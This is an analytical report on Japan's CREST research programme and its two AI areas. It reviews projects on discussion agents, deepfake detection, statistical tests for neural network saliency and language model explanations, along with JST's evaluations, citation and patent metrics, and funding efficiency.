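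The team also ran four experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, each with 20 to 200 people. Questionnaires showed that ethnic prejudice and anxiety about other groups fell when conversational agents encouraged the discussion and rose when the agents did not. Aizawa did not report how large these changes were or how long they lasted. The experiments are some of the area's best evidence that AI can change how people see one another, but they do not show whether the participants trusted the AI or whether they should have trusted it.

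In its fiscal 2024 report to JST, the team wrote that in other experiments, people who brainstormed with AI agents in different roles produced more ideas, and more varied ones. The team also developed a measure of discussion quality, based on an existing index, that a language model can apply automatically. The measure partly meets the advisers' request for objective evaluation. At a public workshop in the city of Saga, the team tested a system that organised what people said and added opinions from virtual citizens. It later took the system to Nagoya, Odawara and other places.

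AGREEBIT, a company that Ito and others founded, sells the platform as D-Agree to local governments, schools and large companies. The team told JST that the project's mid-term target was to build one prototype and run at least three social experiments, which a team could do without improving any decisions.

### Detecting fake faces

Echizen's team works on making fake media, detecting it and removing its harmful effects. Its best-known product, SYNTHETIQ VISION, lets other software check over the web whether a face in a video is fake. By fiscal 2022 a company had decided to use it, according to the team's report to JST. The team holds a basic patent on the detection method and has licensed the program to several Japanese companies for a fee. The advisers called the resulting service the first of its kind in Japan.

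The team has kept working on the method. In fiscal 2024 it reported to JST that vision transformers (a type of image model) trained on images without human labels can extract features that help detect deepfakes. The team also identified ten communication techniques used in propaganda and proposed a way to detect them.

Neither Aizawa nor the panel gave an error rate for SYNTHETIQ VISION, and having paying customers is evidence of demand rather than accuracy. The panel wanted researchers to state a detector's limits. One that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would flag 10,000 in every million, and one that works on today's fakes may miss those from a new generator.

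The project has also strongly influenced research policy. Government ministries asked the team for advice on AI-generated disinformation, and its members won places in four other national projects. The advisers said the project had helped start wider national research on fake media.

### Testing what a neural network finds

A neural network that examines a medical scan can highlight the region that most influenced its answer. A doctor needs to know whether that region really differs from its surroundings or the network has picked out noise. An ordinary significance test is misleading because the network has already searched the whole image for a region that stands out.

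If an image contains 100 independent patches of pure noise, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging any one patch, but its chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Testing only the most striking patch will therefore produce a false discovery almost every time.

Takeuchi's team solves this problem with selective inference, a method that statisticians first developed for choosing variables in linear models, as the team explained to JST. The test compares the highlighted region only with what noise would produce in cases where the network would have made the same choice. If p is the test's p-value and α the chosen error rate, then when there is only noise:

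P(p ≤ α | the network selected this region) = α

At α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% even though the network has already searched the image.

The difficulty is working out which images would have led a complicated network to the same choice. To do this, the team built software that imitates automatic differentiation, which traces a calculation step by step when a neural network learns. The software let the team apply the tests to transformers and to diffusion models, which generate images. Aizawa described these tests as the first for deep learning models to have a guarantee that holds for limited amounts of data.

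JST (2023) lists two of the team's main papers, *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-driven Salient Region* and a study of software that finds similar microscope images of malignant lymphoma. The team has published its code and works with manufacturers and other companies on quality assurance. A pathologist with one of Japan's largest diagnostic practices is helping the team test AI in diagnosis.

This result comes closest of the four to the clear guarantee the panel requested. The test limits false alarms if its assumptions about the noise are correct. A doctor cannot use it to determine whether the highlighted region matters medically or whether the diagnosis is right.

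### Inside language models

A language model can give a sensible reason for an answer without having used that reason to reach it. Inui's team wants faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what happened inside the model. To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers first need to know how the model stores and uses facts.

A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. In its fiscal 2024 report to JST, the team wrote that numerical facts about people or things, such as a year of birth, lie along a few directions in that space. A later paper found that models use these directions when they reason. The team also studied how models search for solutions to multi-step problems.

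If a model's explanation includes a comparison of two dates, researchers could in principle check whether the model used the directions that represent dates. This would be a much stronger test than judging whether the explanation sounds plausible. But the method so far covers only simple numerical facts, and most explanations involve more than that.

The panel said this work had a strong international presence. In 2023 the advisers found no use yet of the project's results outside research, although joint work with companies had begun. They also thought the project's two halves, on AI that can explain itself and on how people receive explanations, were not well enough connected.

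In online experiments, Inui's team found that more people than expected avoided fact-checks of false claims they believed. An accurate warning from Echizen's detector about a fake video may therefore have little effect on the people who most need it. Changing the order and presentation of fact-check articles could help reduce this avoidance.

### The area that followed

In 2025 JST opened a related area under Kiyoshi Izumi, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The call for proposals, JST's *Creation of Interdisciplinary System Foundation for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society* (2025), covers safe coexistence between people and AI, cooperation among different AI systems, and groups in which several people work with several AIs. Each team can again receive at most 300 million yen over up to five and a half years.

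Izumi's design responds most clearly to the lack of social science. In the 2021 call, published by JST, Aizawa asked applicants to consider including scholars in ethics, law and other fields if necessary. Izumi recommends that teams include researchers from the humanities and social sciences from the start. JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* lists six projects chosen in 2025, and one of them, on transport, disaster prevention and urban development, includes a professor of policy science.

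The advisers are less varied. JST's *Creation of Interdisciplinary System Foundation for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society* lists ten, including Ito and Yuko Murakami, a philosopher of information who also advised Aizawa. Most of the others work in engineering or computing, and none has a post in a department of law, sociology or public policy, so Izumi's teams may have more social scientists than the group that judges them.

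The call also does little to define trust. It asks for reliability, fairness and safety, but does not define them or require applicants to state the limits of what they can guarantee. Some projects need such limits. Kazunori Terada's team promises a framework that guarantees the reliability and safety of AI that infers what people think and feel. Kazutoshi Sasahara's team plans AI that estimates and adjusts how ready a person is to trust. This addresses the human side of the problem, but the team needs a way to tell when more trust would be a mistake.

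Daisuke Bekki's project has a more specific plan for checking AI. In *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, Bekki proposes to test a language model's reasoning with a separate system that uses formal grammar and logic. Language experts can follow each step of that system's calculations, and the team wants to apply it to fact-checking, contract review and patent examination. Bekki previously worked on Inui's team, Sasahara on Echizen's, and Terada with Yamada's. These links carry knowledge from one area to the next, but the call adds no requirement for teams within the area to work together.

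Izumi also lets teams revise their targets at the mid-term evaluation, which makes it easier to respond to new technology. This formalises the kind of changes that Aizawa improvised. The final panel will need to compare the results with both the original and the revised targets, or a team could appear successful because it had lowered its aims.

JST's *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業 2026 年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (2026) announced that Izumi's area would accept joint proposals with French teams, and that the French research agency ANR would fund the French share. JST had already invited joint proposals with France in Aizawa's area, but all eight failed. Because applicants cannot submit both a joint proposal and an ordinary one, that record may discourage some from applying jointly.

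## What outside reviews and measurements show

JST organised or paid for much of the outside evidence on CREST. Most of this evidence covers every field of science, and AI is a small part of it. It still helps in judging the two AI areas because it includes comparisons that their panels did not make.

### The international reviews

JST lists four international reviews of its strategic basic research programme, which includes CREST and its sister schemes. The reviews date from 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021.

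The reviewers became less independent over time. JST's *The 2nd International Evaluation of Strategic Basic Research Program* (2011) had a committee of six overseas and seven Japanese outside experts. *The 3rd International Evaluation of Strategic Basic Research Program* (2016) had five overseas and seven Japanese outside experts. *The 4th Strategic Basic Research Programs International Review* (2021) had only three overseas experts, alongside seven of JST's own programme directors. These directors assess proposed research areas and supervisors, so they were reviewing a system they help to run. The chair, Yuko Harayama, was an executive director of the research institute RIKEN, and one of the overseas experts came from ANR, JST's French funding partner.

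JST made this change because it wanted to discuss how to improve the programme, and it renamed the exercise from "evaluation" to "review". People who know a programme well may give better advice on improving it, but their approval is weaker evidence that it works.

The 2016 committee gave the programme the top grade, "Excellent", and pointed to its many leading researchers in immunology, chemistry and materials science, fields in which Japan is strong. Its main comment on information technology was that projects often led to start-ups and licences, which it took as a sign that the field leans towards applications. This is reasonable, but software companies are also cheap to found, so a large number of start-ups need not mean that the research was more useful.

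The committee, whose report JST published, also thought that the whole programme was moving towards applications. It recommended a broader range of basic research, since even the more basic projects had produced many results with practical potential. Later that year the AI innovation area began, and Etoh asked some applicants for business models. This advice also applied to Etoh's area, which both its mid-term panel and Etoh later found had too little basic research.

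### Citations and patents

For the fourth review, JST compared papers from CREST, PRESTO and ERATO with Japanese papers in general. It used Scopus, a commercial database of research papers:

| Measure | The three schemes | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations per paper | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Share of papers in the most-cited 10% | About 20% | About half the schemes' share |
| Share of papers in the most-cited 1% | About 2.5% | A third to a half of the schemes' share |

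These figures show that the programme supports researchers whose work other scientists cite often, but not that it made the work better. If a fifth of a group's papers were already in the top 10% before it joined CREST, and the funding changed nothing, JST would still report 20%. The problem is serious for CREST because it is so selective. Etoh accepted 13% of the applications he received, and Aizawa accepted 9%.

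JST's figures also combine all fields, so they don't show how often other researchers cite the AI areas' papers. A high average could come entirely from chemistry and biology papers.

JST also surveys researchers a year after their projects end. In the surveys of fiscal 2017 to 2019, CREST projects averaged roughly two to five patent applications each, a rough benchmark for the AI innovation area, whose mid-term panel complained about patents. Etoh counted 29 applications by November 2020, and the final panel counted 12 from the second phase. The counts probably overlap, so the area's total was at most 41, or 2.3 for each of the 18 original teams. That is near the bottom of the CREST range, which gives the complaint some support even though the panel's own figure was doubtful. The trusted AI area had filed an average of only half an application per team by its mid-term evaluation, but its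 teams were still working.

The benchmark is a little unfair to both areas because it includes projects on materials and devices, where patents matter more than they do for software a team wants to give away.

### What JST thought was wrong with its evaluations

The 2016 committee advised JST to study how foreign agencies evaluate research and to invest in trained evaluators and data analysis. JST followed the first recommendation in 2019 and 2020, when it interviewed foreign officials and hired the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, to examine ten funding bodies in North America and Europe.

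JST concluded that its own system was unusual in several ways:

- None of the foreign agencies it examined graded its programmes.
- The foreign agencies used ten or more evaluators with varied backgrounds, about twice as many as a JST panel.
- JST's panels answered two broad questions, while the foreign evaluators worked through lists of specific ones, including whether the research topic had been a sensible choice.
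- Some agencies evaluated selected programmes every three or four years. JST set up more than 20 panels a year, which took a lot of staff time and money.

JST's main remedy was a plan for one larger panel per broad field. A single panel on information technology could have judged the AI innovation area, the trusted AI area and neighbouring areas by the same standard. JST also wanted these panels to suggest future objectives, and planned to look for a way to pass their advice to MEXT.

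As part of the proposal, JST suggested that programme directors attend the panel meetings. This would have made the panels less independent, because directors who had assessed a supervisor before the appointment would be present while outsiders judged the result.

JST also wanted to use some of the savings from dropping follow-up evaluations to trace the effects of outstanding results about ten years after an area ends. For the AI innovation area, that would be around 2034, which matches Etoh's request for a ten-year wait.

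The institute's summary of its work for JST describes another approach, used for the US National Science Foundation's EFRI programme, which resembles CREST in the size of its projects and its use of several research groups per project. About every four years, outside experts review whether EFRI's range of projects gives new fields and industries a better chance to emerge, rather than focusing on its success rate or on whether it has produced a few outstanding projects. The institute thought this approach would work very well for programmes like JST's, whose effects take a long time to appear.

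By this standard, the AI innovation area would probably do well on variety and risk-taking, but it would do less well on coverage because it had no project on the basic technology behind language models.

### The ministry's yearly grade

MEXT assesses JST every year. The ministry is separate from JST, but it funds CREST and sets its objectives, so it has a stake in the outcome. JST grades itself first, and the ministry then consults an advisory council before deciding. On 30 July 2026, JST's list of evaluations included its own report for fiscal 2025, but the latest assessment it showed from the minister was for fiscal 2024.

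In that assessment, the ministry graded JST on a scale from D up to S, which means "particularly outstanding" results or the prospect of them. It gave the agency an A overall and an S for the group of activities that includes CREST, the same grades as in the two previous years. The ministry praised the strategic basic research programme for its steady output of high-quality papers, its international networks and the researchers it had trained. The overall summary does not mention any AI project.

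The advisory council noted that the standard grade under the ministry's rules is B, but that in recent years A appears to have become the norm for the research agencies the ministry oversees. JST had found the same drift in its evaluations of research areas. An S still means more than an A, but it applies to a large group of activities, so it can't be attributed to an individual CREST area.

The assessment also shows how closely the ministry and JST work together on AI. JST's think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy, held four seminars and workshops on cooperation between people and AI in September and October 2024. The ministry then used the results in its 2025 strategic objective on a society in which people and AI live and work together, and it praised JST for this kind of contribution. In effect, JST helps to shape an objective and then runs the research that serves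 it. This is a sensible way to use expertise, but it gives neither side much reason to ask whether the objective was a mistake.

The two AI areas also belonged to the AIP Network Lab, JST's half of the national AIP project that MEXT started in 2016. The other half was a new research centre at RIKEN. The lab used its own money to fund proposals by young members of CREST teams, give extra support to projects on drug discovery and nursing care, and extend some of the best projects after their CREST funding ended. JST described these activities in 2020 without measuring their effect. The lab's funding makes CREST itself harder to evaluate, because a team's later results may be due to both sources of money.

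### Which papers belong to CREST?

Any count of CREST papers depends on which papers are credited to CREST. Yasuhiro Yamashita of JST and Takayuki Hayashi, then at Japan's national body for university evaluation, studied this problem in 2015. Hayashi later chaired the expert panel for JST's comparison with foreign agencies.

They looked for CREST papers published from 2009 to 2013 in Web of Science, another large database, using three methods:

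| Method | Papers found |
|---|---|
| Papers listed in the projects' reports to JST | 9,958 |
| Papers whose acknowledgements thank CREST | 5,898 |
| Papers that give CREST or one of its projects as an author's affiliation | 15,595 |

The third method works because JST asks researchers to list it as an affiliation. Only 7,326 of those 15,595 papers named CREST explicitly.

The project reports omit many of the papers that the other methods find. Only 3,086 papers both appeared in a report and acknowledged CREST. This is 31% of the papers in the reports and 52% of the papers with an acknowledgement. Together, the three methods found 22,301 different papers, of which only 1,649 were found by all three.

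The reports miss papers because many come out around the end of a project or later, after the team has submitted its final report. The papers that Yamashita and Hayashi found only through acknowledgements were concentrated from the fifth year after a project began. A panel that evaluates an area as it closes will therefore miss some of its last papers, which may be among its most mature.

The reports also include papers with a weak link to CREST. Yamashita and Hayashi looked at papers that appeared in a report but did not mention CREST in their acknowledgements or affiliations. In projects with more than 100 papers, these made up roughly 20% to 70% of the total. Nearly all of them shared at least one author with the project's other papers. But in nine of the ten largest projects, 78% to 98% of the corresponding authors, who usually take responsibility for a paper, did not appear on those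 other papers. In several cases, a group at a foreign university had led the work and a CREST researcher was one of many co-authors. Of all the papers found only in reports, 68% acknowledged other funders.

This also affects measures of quality. Papers that were listed in a report and also acknowledged CREST were the most likely to be highly cited. Very few of the papers found only in reports were among the top 1% most cited. However, papers that acknowledged more funders also tended to have more citations, so a project could raise its average by listing papers from large collaborations in which CREST had a small part.

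The panels' counts for the two AI areas may have similar problems, since the panels relied heavily on reports from inside the areas. The size of the error could differ, because Yamashita and Hayashi studied all of CREST before either area existed and left out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their best work. To fix the problem, they proposed that researchers include a standard project number in every acknowledgement, which would let anyone check a panel's count without asking the team.

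### Papers per yen

Even with perfect counts, dividing papers by money would not tell us which AI area was more productive. The final panel for the AI innovation area counted 600 papers from the second phase, and the mid-term panel for the trusted AI area counted 576. The result depends on which money we include:

| Area | Money included | Million yen | Papers per 100 million yen |
|---|---|---|---|
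| AI innovation area | Second-phase spending | 3,181.0 | 18.9 |
| AI innovation area | Spending in both phases | 4,763.7 | 12.6 |
| Trusted AI area | All planned funding | 3,729 | 15.4 |
| Trusted AI area | Two-thirds of planned funding | 2,486 | 23.2 |

The AI innovation area leads by 18.9 to 15.4 if we compare its second-phase spending with all planned funding, but it falls behind if we include its first phase. Neither comparison is fair. Second-phase papers often build on first-phase research, so leaving out the earlier money understates their cost, while including it without counting the first-phase papers overstates it.

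The trusted AI area's figures have a different problem, because its planned funding runs until 2028 but its paper count stops at the mid-term evaluation. The last row is based on the assumption that the teams had spent two-thirds of their money by then. That share is only an illustration, but with it the area ranks clearly first.

Shared funding distorts all four figures, because a paper counts in full even if CREST paid for only a tenth of it and another agency paid for the rest. Etoh also gave papers little weight.

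### What would show that the money made a difference

The best evidence would compare CREST teams with similar teams that did not get the money. The obvious comparison group is JST's many rejected applicants. Etoh and Aizawa turned down 238 applications between them. A researcher could compare how the two groups' papers, patents and companies changed after the decision. Measuring the change, not just the final totals, would remove some of the advantage the winners already had.

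Canada's science and engineering research council, NSERC, has found that rejected applicants are unwilling to help evaluate the programme they applied to, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's summary for JST. The institute suggested asking for their cooperation in the rejection letter and collecting data on them regularly. Papers and patents are public, so JST could collect some of this data without the applicants' help.

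Etoh's selection method creates another difficulty. Economists often compare applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with those just below it, because the two groups should be nearly the same. Etoh ignored average scores, so his area had no such cut-off. His stage gate isn't a good substitute, because only five groups left CREST at that point and he had judged their prospects first.

### Japan's standing in AI

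The evidence least directly related to CREST covers Japan as a whole, and it is not encouraging. In 2020, JST wrote that Japan's research strength had stayed about level while other advanced countries improved. In its August 2026 review of JST, MEXT went further and described a decline. It listed weak investment, slow growth in the number of researchers, a long-term fall in new doctorates and Japan's failure to become a centre of the international research community. It also said that competition in generative AI had intensified.

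CREST should not be blamed for the national figures, because a programme this small could succeed completely without visibly changing them. Its two AI areas together cost about 8.5 billion yen over 12 years, or roughly 700 million a year. That is less than 2% of JST's current yearly budget for strategic basic research, which is only part of what Japan spends on science.

International rankings also depend on what other countries do. If Japan increased its AI papers from 100 to 120 while the world total rose from 1,000 to 2,000, Japan's share would fall from 10% to 6% even though it was producing more. A rise in Japan's share would not prove that CREST worked, because it might come from company laboratories, RIKEN or a slowdown in other countries.

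In response to the decline, MEXT wants to make strategic basic research, which includes programmes like CREST, JST's top priority and increase support for it during the agency's next five-year term, which begins in April 2027. The national decline does not show that CREST is the best way to reverse it, although the ministry's decision may be right. The ministry also wants JST's new targets to have specific indicators suited to each field.
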